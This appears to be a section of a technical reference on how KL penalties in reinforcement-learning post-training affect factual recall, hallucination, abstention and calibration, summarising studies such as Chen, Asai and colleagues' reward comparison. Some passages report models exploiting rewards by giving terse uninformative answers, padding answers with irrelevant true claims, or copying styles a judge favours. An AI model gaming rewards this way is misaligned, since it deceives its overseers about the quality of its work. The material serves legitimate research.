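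### Three rewards with a KL penalty

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, measured false statements and forced-answer accuracy separately. They started with two reasoning models that Alibaba had already fully trained, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They then trained them further with GRPO and a KL penalty, using real user requests that called for checkable facts. They compared three rewards:

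- A general quality reward, in which another language model rated each response from 0 to 10.
- VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and calculates the share that web documents support.
- A binary factual reward, in which another model compared the whole response with retrieved web pages. The response earned 1 if that model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so declining to answer also earned 1.

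The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The second column is the share of claims that were false, averaged over biographies and answers about varied subjects from WildHalu. The third is the share of all PopQA questions that the model answered incorrectly when it could say "I don't know". For the last two columns, the model had to give an answer.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | False PopQA answers, free to decline | PopQA correct, forced | GPQA correct, forced |
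|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 71.2% | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| General quality | 65.4% | 68.8% | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 19.6% | 47.7% |
| Binary factual | 37.5% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 48.8% |

The general quality reward made long answers less accurate and the binary reward made them much more accurate, but forced-answer accuracy on PopQA hardly changed with either reward. The smaller model showed a similar pattern. With the binary reward, the share of false claims in its long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. Its forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

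The quality reward probably failed because it gave so little weight to accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 out of 10. With so small a difference, a detailed answer with a mistake can easily score higher than a shorter answer without one.

### Where the false answers went

Qwen3-8B gave fewer false answers on PopQA because it abstained more often. Chen, Asai and colleagues report how often it answered falsely and how accurate it was when it did answer, and we can calculate from these figures how often it abstained.

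| PopQA, free to decline | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| After training with the binary reward | 18% | 27% | 55% |

The model gave slightly fewer correct answers, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% because it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. The model's knowledge stayed about the same, but it guessed less often. The invented example at the start of this reference shows a similar change in the opposite direction.

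The formula for the optimal policy predicts part of this result. A correct answer and "I don't know" both earn a reward of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same, and both should become more likely as false answers become less likely. On PopQA, however, only abstention increased. The formula describes the best policy for the prompts used in training, and PopQA's questions came from a different source. A model can apply a habit of declining when unsure to new questions, but learning one date doesn't help it answer a question about another.

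Forced-answer accuracy may also have stayed level for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks, which included the forced-answer versions of PopQA and GPQA. They don't report the KL divergence at the end of each run, and it may have differed widely between the three rewards. The VeriScore run was also about half as long as the others. There was no run at β = 0, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have fallen without the penalty.

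The sample also looks small, since every PopQA percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions. If so, the change from 20.2% to 20.6% is a difference of two questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The result rules out a collapse in recall but not a loss of one or two points, which could fall mainly on obscure subjects.

### What a weaker penalty changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues also compared two values of β with the binary reward. At β = 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. These contained few claims that could be false, so they earned the reward and lowered the hallucination rate. But the model did worse on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how helpful responses are. At β = 0.003, the model kept its answers informative and still made fewer false claims than before training.

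The paper does not name the model used for this comparison, but it was probably Qwen3-4B. The main experiments used β = 0.003 for that model and β = 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, whose AlpacaEval score hardly changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. If so, β = 0.001 was too weak to keep Qwen3-4B from exploiting the reward but strong enough for Qwen3-8B, so neither value is a general recommendation.

The weaker penalty would have looked successful if judged only by hallucination rate, but the stronger one preserved the model's tendency to give a useful answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not report forced-answer accuracy for the two values of β, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model lost any facts under the weaker penalty.

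Changing the reward instead of β led the model to exploit factual rewards in other ways. When the reward was the share of claims that did not contradict the documents, the model added true but less relevant statements. When a rating from 0 to 10 replaced the binary score, it adopted styles that the judging model favoured. The binary reward kept answers useful in the main experiments, but the β comparison shows that the model could exploit it too when the KL penalty was weak.

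In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), a small penalty (β = 0.001) also did little to stop models from learning their own mistakes. It reduced this effect by an average of 0.52 points compared with no penalty.

### Rewarding correct answers

Training may not need a KL penalty if the reward depends on matching a known correct answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method for training models to give the same answer however a user words a question. For questions with short answers, the researchers rewarded both agreement between answers and overlap with the correct answer, and set the KL coefficient β to 0. Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 56% to 77%. For open-ended questions, they had no correct answers, so they rewarded agreement alone and set β to 0.05. Accuracy,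 as judged by another model, rose from 74% to 78% on one dataset and fell from 61% to 59% on the other.

They reason that a model can satisfy a reward for agreement by giving the same trivial or wrong answer every time, and that the penalty discourages this. The penalty is mostly unnecessary when the correct answer is known. They recommend choosing β by checking accuracy on separate questions, because a lower β always allows a higher agreement reward. This advice concerns exploiting the reward rather than forgetting. The models also had retrieved documents, so the higher TriviaQA score may reflect better use of those documents rather than better recall. The researchers did not compare a range of β values.

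In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer short factual questions from memory, without documents to consult and without writing out any reasoning first. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training. The table gives the results for two of the models.

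| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 69.9% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 31.4% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

A policy that answers more questions correctly than its reference must have moved away from the reference on those questions, so preventing that movement would have prevented the gain. SimpleQA was the exception because the models rarely answered its questions correctly to begin with, which left training few correct answers to reinforce.

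Yang and colleagues' reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary factual reward gives it the same score as a correct answer. Yang and colleagues' reward raised accuracy, while the binary reward cut false answers without changing forced-answer accuracy much. Yang and colleagues did not report how often their models declined to answer, so their results don't show how the number of false answers changed when a model was free to abstain.

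### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies isolates the effect of KL divergence on recall. *RL's Razor* comes closer in that its main result plots forgetting against measured divergence rather than β, but most of its benchmarks don't test facts. A better experiment would plot closed-book recall (answering from memory, without documents) against KL and compare the results across several rewards.

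Since the same β can lead to different divergences, the runs should match on final KL instead, which Ziegler and colleagues' controller could arrange. Every run should start from the same SFT model and train on the same prompts, with at least three rewards:

- a general quality rating;
- a factual reward that gives nothing for abstention;
- a factual reward that gives full credit for abstention.

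For each reward, researchers would train to several levels of KL and repeat each run with different random seeds. Some runs should reach a given level with a penalty, and others by stopping early or lowering the learning rate. If two runs have the same reward and the same KL but only the penalised one stays factually accurate, the penalty does something that other ways of limiting divergence do not. Researchers would need to measure KL on both factual questions and training prompts, since a small average on one set doesn't guarantee a small average on the other. They would also need to measure it in both directions.

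Each model would then answer the same questions twice, first with the option to decline and then without it. The first test gives the shares of correct, false and declined answers, and the second gives forced-answer accuracy. Scoring the two tests separately distinguishes forgetting from guessing. As Kaplan and colleagues note, a known fact that the model can no longer produce becomes a hallucination in a closed-book test.

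The questions should range from common facts to rare ones. They can be grouped by PopQA's popularity figures or, as Yang and colleagues did, by how often the model gave the correct answer in 128 samples before training. Among questions the model initially got wrong, training fixed 6–13% when the correct answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% when it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. The same count could show whether the model first loses the facts it recalls only occasionally. The count is an imperfect measure of what the model knows, because an answer with a 1% probability has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples.

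Each group needs enough questions to reveal a small loss. Suppose training turns 4% of answers in a group from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 2 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that loss is about 0.8 points, so the experiment would probably detect it. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the loss would be indistinguishable from noise.

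Log-probabilities would show changes that accuracy misses. If the probability of the right treaty date falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and that of the wrong date rises from 0.25 to 0.40, a test that takes the most likely answer still marks the model correct. But the log-odds of the right date over the wrong one have fallen from 0.88 to 0.12, and a little more training could reverse them. The researchers should add up the probabilities of all acceptable wordings of the true answer and, separately, of the most likely false one. They need both totals because, as Yuan's DPO experiment showed, a true answer can become less probable while its lead over false answers grows.

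If forced-answer accuracy falls by the same amount at a given KL under every reward, limiting divergence protects factual knowledge in general. If it falls under the quality reward but rises under a factual one at the same KL, the direction of the model's change matters more than its size. Forced-answer accuracy could also stay level while the rate of false answers varies with the reward, as in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment. In that case, trainers worried about false statements would gain more from changing how the reward treats guessing than from raising β.

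## Are facts erased, or does the model answer differently?

When a model starts getting a date wrong after training, its benchmark score drops by the same amount whether the network has lost the date or still stores it and gives another answer. The distinction matters because the KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it can discourage the model from answering differently but does not directly constrain what the weights store.

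### Where the network keeps a fact

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for stored facts with causal tracing. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact by running the model three times:

1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and judges it TRUE or FALSE. The researchers save every hidden state.
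2. The model reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers save these hidden states too.
3. The model reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the first run. This is called patching.

They repeated the third run for every layer and token. If patching one state moves the answer from FALSE toward TRUE, that state carries information about the fact. They averaged the results over all the statement pairs in a dataset to map each state's influence on a scale from 0 to 1.

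The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its fully post-trained Instruct version were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.981 and 0.998 across seven datasets. In both models, the influential states were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlations were about as high for a version post-trained with SFT alone. One dataset contained facts from that version's SFT data, so the agreement extended to facts used in fine-tuning.

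Du and colleagues also patched hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. So the post-trained model could still use the base model's representations of facts, and it had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

### A direction for truth

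A model can also represent whether a statement is true. Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting vector, the truthfulness direction, was very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct models.

A simple classifier built from the base model's truth direction used the Instruct model's hidden states to tell true statements about cities from false ones with 95.9% accuracy. A classifier built from the Instruct model's own direction reached 94.7%, and on the other five datasets the two differed by at most 3.8 points. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states also changed its TRUE and FALSE answers about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

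The same method did find a change in how the models represent refusing a request. Adding its own refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. So the similarity of the truthfulness directions isn't just a result of the method missing changes.

This is good evidence that post-training leaves the general machinery for simple facts in place. It is much weaker evidence that every fact survives:

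- The statements are short and mostly about common knowledge, such as which country a city is in. Two of the datasets only compare numbers. Recognising a true statement is also easier than producing an obscure date unaided.
- The maps show where information sits and not what it is. A wrong date could occupy the same place as the right one, and an average over hundreds of pairs would hide a few changed facts.
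- The scaling sets the lower half of the range to zero, which removes small differences and may raise the correlations. Even so, individual points on the Llama maps differed by up to 0.5.
- Causal tracing needs a model that answers well. When an SFT version of Mistral-7B kept calling false statements about Spanish words true, the correlation with the base model fell to −0.08. Du and colleagues concluded that patching could not locate the knowledge in that case. The method therefore fails where the question of erasure is most pressing.

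They did not compare training with and without a KL penalty, so the stability they found can't be credited to one.

### Forgetting that reverses

Recovering an apparently forgotten fact is more direct evidence that the model's weights still hold it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost. It also reports that old facts can return even when training continues on new facts alone.

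Researchers trained a small model on invented biographies until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The new people's hometowns, employers and other details all came from one half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts whose answers were in the other half collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

The collapse happens because the network represents questions about different people's hometowns similarly. An update that favours the new people's cities therefore shifts the hidden states for everyone in the same direction. The new answers then score higher than the old facts, but the differences between the people learned earlier remain. Subtracting the average shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse.

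Recovery begins as the model learns the new facts individually. The network normalises its hidden states to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one person from another. This eventually hurts predictions about the new people too, so training removes the shift. However, changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

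Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked old facts it had previously recalled correctly. Recall of the old facts dropped whether the new ones concerned invented people or real products, but it recovered only with the invented people. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction added no information about the old facts, so the weights must still have held them.

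The study found both a shared loss of access that can be reversed and a slower erosion of individual facts. It used only one pretrained model and did not involve reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. It shows that a fall in recall can be mostly a loss of access, but we can't infer how much of the forgetting after RLHF is of this kind.

### Reaching more of what the weights hold

Even with the same weights, a model can recall more or fewer facts depending on how it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets of factual questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it, although most of the questions didn't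 require multi-step reasoning.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from producing more tokens. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when it answered directly. Recalling related facts also helped, but when those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false. A model that training has made terser could therefore seem to have forgotten facts that it would recall if it wrote more before answering.

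Training can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions without documents to consult. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It received a reward of 1 for an exact match with the correct answer or 0.5 for a longer answer that contained it, and lost 0.1 for using the wrong format.

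They compared this with SFT on reasoning that the original model had written before reaching a correct answer. For the scores below, another model extracted one answer from each response, and the researchers checked whether that extracted answer contained an accepted answer.

| Test | Before training | SFT on its own correct reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
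| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gains from reinforcement learning were statistically significant on every test except SimpleQA. Under stricter exact-match scoring, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase probably came from the model learning to answer with only a short phrase.

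Training on TriviaQA did not systematically teach the model the answers to the other tests, so its gains on those tests most likely came from better access to facts it had already stored. Its reasoning changed little. The average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner.

This gain, like those Yang and colleagues found, required the policy to move away from its reference. If both models sample their answers, a rise from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA requires an average reverse KL of at least 0.021 nats per response on those questions. The run included a light KL penalty (β = 0.01), which did not prevent the improvement. Ma and Hewitt did not compare values of β, but a much stronger penalty would have resisted the same changes that improved recall.

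### Accuracy without calibration

A model can also keep its accuracy while losing its calibration, so that its confidence becomes a poor guide to when it is right.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the base model as highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU and said that post-training hurt its calibration significantly, which made its probabilities less useful for deciding which answers to trust. But its average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% after RLHF.

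Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern in open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and maths when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one set of models built from Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

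They attribute this to the training loss. As Kalai and colleagues argue, pretraining tends to correct miscalibration because doing so lowers the loss. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reward maximisation do not, so they lack this correction.

More training can restore calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In models trained on human preferences, the gap was between 14 and 20 percentage points. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant subjects reduced it to between 2 and 7. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a gap of 3.4 points after SFT on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Both methods trained on correct answers, so the models may have learned calibration anew rather than recovered the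 base model's.

Post-training can also make answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base model. A wrong answer to one phrasing of a question is therefore even weaker evidence that a fact is gone.

### How a penalised reward produces overconfidence

A reward can favour confident answers in two ways. The simpler way is to reward a confident tone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Suppose a reference model hedges half its answers, and the reward is 0.2 higher for a flat statement than for a hedged one. At β = 0.1, the log-odds rule multiplies the odds of a flat statement by exp(2), so the optimal policy hedges only 12% of the time. If true and false dates get the same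 bonus, the model retains as much knowledge as before but gives less warning when an answer is uncertain.

The other way is for the reward to be higher for answers that the model already considers likely. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, analyse the case where the reward is the logarithm of the reference model's own probability. Giving that reward a weight c and putting it into the formula for the optimal policy yields

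$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{c\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 for any positive c, so probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones. A larger β makes this shift smaller but cannot remove it.

For example, take 100 questions with two possible answers each. The reference model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.60, and that answer is right on 60 of the questions, so the model is calibrated. With β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

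| Weight c | Confidence in preferred answer | Accuracy of preferred answer | Accuracy of sampled answers | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 60% | 54% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 99% | 60% | 60% | 0.45 |

Sharpening leaves the preferred answers unchanged and makes sampled answers slightly more accurate. However, an application that displays an answer only if the model is at least 80% confident would display none of these answers with the reference model. With the policy in the last row, it would display nearly all the preferred ones, and 40% of them would be false.

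In principle, we can recover the reference distribution by raising the policy's probabilities to the power 1/(1 + c/β) and rescaling them. For one-token answers, this is the same as sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. For longer answers, Tomihari and Sato show that adjusting the temperature token by token does not have the same effect as changing the probabilities of whole responses.

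Real rewards can be correlated with the reference model's probabilities, even though they do not use them directly. If a model is calibrated, its likelier answers are right more often, so a reward for correct answers favours likely answers on average. Xiao and colleagues describe a related effect in preference training, where the model comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than human raters do, and this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions.

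### The losses a penalty could prevent

A KL penalty is better suited to limiting changes in how a model answers than to protecting the facts it stores. If the reference model is calibrated, keeping the policy's divergence from it low on factual questions would also keep the policy close to calibrated. The divergence would have to be very low, though, because 0.018 nats was enough to add nine points of overconfidence in the example.

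The penalty might also prevent the kind of collapse Palit and colleagues observed. A shared shift that hides old facts changes the model's answers to questions about them, so a penalty computed on those questions would discourage the shift. This may partly explain why Kaplan and colleagues' penalty, which covered known facts, worked so well.

Slow erosion is harder to prevent because it affects facts one at a time, and a small average KL doesn't rule out a large change to any single fact. None of these studies trained the same model with and without a KL penalty and then tried to recover the missing facts, so nobody has measured how much of either loss the penalty prevents.

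## Did removing the KL penalty make reasoning models hallucinate more?

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, began dropping the KL penalty in 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI reported that its newest reasoning models made more false statements about people than an older one did. Dropping the penalty may not explain the increase. In experiments, models trained with a penalty also began to state more falsehoods, and changing the reward or the training questions had large effects even when β, the penalty's weight, stayed the same. The penalties in these experiments were very weak, so a strong one might have a different effect.

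### Why developers dropped the penalty

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says the KL penalty now plays a smaller role because the checkers used in RLVR are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

A checker can still reward bad reasoning. The Interconnects newsletter post *Recent reasoning research* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the training data for Kimi k1.5, an early reasoning model. A model could reason incorrectly about these questions and still guess the right answer, and the checker would reward the whole response.

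Another reason for dropping the penalty is that learning to reason requires moving far from the starting model. A base model writes short solutions, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, checking and revising as it goes. A policy that differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token accumulates 400 nats over 8,000 tokens. If the trainer sums the divergence over the whole response, even β = 0.001 subtracts 0.4 from a maximum reward of 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO to train a base model directly with a reward for correct answers alone, reports the most stable training and the best results with no KL term. DAPO also argues that a long-reasoning model has to move too far from its start for the constraint to make sense.

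The reference model also uses memory and computing time, because the trainer must store a second set of weights and run every response through it. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the copy takes up 64 gigabytes. The developers of Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, listed this saving as a benefit of removing the penalty. Mistral dropped the penalty when training its reasoning model Magistral because the policy moved far from the reference anyway, so keeping the copy didn't justify the extra computation.

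Other developers kept the penalty. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 using GRPO with a small KL coefficient, β = 0.001. Nvidia's ProRL, which trained a small reasoning model for an unusually long time, kept a penalty but periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy. According to Interconnects, removing the penalty makes sense when RLVR starts from a base model, but the penalty could still help when training starts from a model that already follows instructions. The second case is more relevant to facts because further training could damage such a model's habits of answering and declining to answer.

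Recipes from 2026 have mostly moved further from the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot has used neither a penalty nor a reference model from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. In tests for TMax, a recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to 0.

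These newer recipes often limit the divergence between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained, instead of the divergence from the reference model. When a model takes dozens of steps with tools, these two policies can differ because the generation software assigns slightly different probabilities from the training software, or because the weights change before a long response is finished. DPPO therefore ignores tokens on which the two policies differ too much. This makes individual updates more reliable but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, so many small updates could still alter the model's factual knowledge.

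### More answers, and more false ones

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025, compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, the test of facts about public figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 declined 37% of them, o3 8% and o4-mini 16%. The false share of attempted answers was then 25% for o1, 36% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini. So o3 guessed much more often than o1 and gave more correct answers, while o4-mini, a smaller model, also guessed more often than o1 but gave fewer correct answers.

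We can't use these figures to test the effect of the penalty, because OpenAI did not disclose whether it used one for any of the three models. Even if o1 had a penalty and o3 did not, the two models probably also differed in their data, rewards and length of training.

A 2026 measurement covers newer open models, although it counts falsehoods in the reasoning and not in the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal used another model to check every sentence of reasoning in 200 correct responses from each of six models. On TriviaQA, between 27% and 46% of sentences contained a false statement. A user who sees only the final answer would miss these statements, but training rewards them along with the answer.

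### Comparing released models

Some published comparisons seem to support the claim that removing the penalty caused more hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from or the closest available related models without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

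| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

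DeepSeek-R1, trained with a KL penalty, was more accurate than its relative DeepSeek-V3, while DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained without one, was less accurate than its base model. But DeepSeek-R1 also went through SFT on reasoning examples, which DAPO-Qwen-32B did not. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost more accuracy on TriviaQA than DAPO-Qwen-32B, although it had no reinforcement learning, only SFT on text written by DeepSeek-R1. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning helps, while either stage alone does harm. They did not train the models themselves, so they could not hold the data, the number of updates or the KL penalty constant.

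Some of the lost accuracy came from models failing to finish an answer or contradicting their own reasoning. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers, 14.7% came from reasoning that repeated itself, sometimes until the model ran out of space. In another 4.3%, the final answer contradicted the reasoning. Together these errors account for at most 12 of the 20 points DeepMath-Zero lost, and fewer if it would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. The test also counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more false answers.

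Large changes to the weights do not explain the losses either. The average weight in GLM-Z1-32B, which improved on both tests, changed almost 300 times as much as the average weight in DeepMath-Zero.

Yao and colleagues also claim that models trained with only one of the two stages lose internal information about their own uncertainty. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer correctly. But nine of the ten accuracies they report for this classifier exactly match the models' TriviaQA scores, and one of the nine is 15.5%, far below chance for a yes-or-no prediction. The table may contain the wrong numbers, so it is poor evidence of lost information. Their separate calibration measurements are more credible. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 4.2 percentage points in DeepMath-Zero and shrank by 2.6 in GLM-Z1-32B.

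A second comparison, in Li and Ng's *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), suggests the opposite for DeepSeek-R1. It used TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a Chinese test), and HaluEval-QA, in which the model must pick the correct one of two answers. Higher scores in the table mean fewer errors.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
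| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a KL penalty and still did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, so this kind of decline can happen without removing the penalty. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three, which contradicts Li and Ng's general claim that models hallucinate much more after large-scale reasoning training.

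The lowest scores probably measure something besides factual knowledge. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing should score about 50%. A model that had forgotten every relevant fact would score higher by guessing, so R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have failed to give its answers in a usable form or systematically preferred the wrong option.

### Do the proposed causes involve the penalty?

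Li and Ng attribute the extra hallucination to rewarding only the final answer, and propose three mechanisms:

- Updates are noisy when correct answers are rare. If the policy is right with probability p, the standard deviation of an update divided by its mean is about √((1 − p)/p). This is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01.
- The policy must keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and many of these are false.
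- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns nothing and has no reward signal pushing it toward another answer.

The first and third mechanisms better explain why training might fail to correct a model than why it would make the model worse, because an update of zero leaves a false answer as likely as before. The second mechanism could increase false answers, but reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, which is why DAPO changed the clipping rule to preserve variety.

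A KL penalty does not directly address any of the three. It could help a model that is stuck on a wrong answer by pulling it back toward a reference that sometimes gives the right one. But the pull from reverse KL becomes very weak once the model assigns the right answer almost no probability.

Li and Ng instead changed what the reward covers. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. When a response with an above-average reward contains a sentence that contradicts the passages, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest of the response more likely. They trained on 2,000 questions that require combining facts and 8,000 maths problems, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA. Ordinary GRPO on the same data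 did worse on HaluEval-QA. So a model trained with a very weak KL penalty can hallucinate less, provided the reward also depends on the accuracy of its factual claims.

### Refusals that disappeared under a penalty

A more controlled experiment tested whether models still decline unanswerable questions. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on competition maths problems, with a KL penalty at β = 0.001 throughout. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

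After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often. On a set of impossible maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Song and colleagues call this drop in refusals a "hallucination tax".

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with impossible ones, made by deleting or blurring essential information, and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table compares training with and without the impossible problems. SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

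| Model | SelfAware refusals, solvable problems only | SelfAware refusals, 10% impossible | MATH-500 accuracy, solvable problems only | MATH-500 accuracy, 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 70% | 70% |

β was the same in both versions, so the differences came from the training questions and what the reward paid for. The tax also appeared with a penalty in place, which means that removing the penalty is not needed to produce it.

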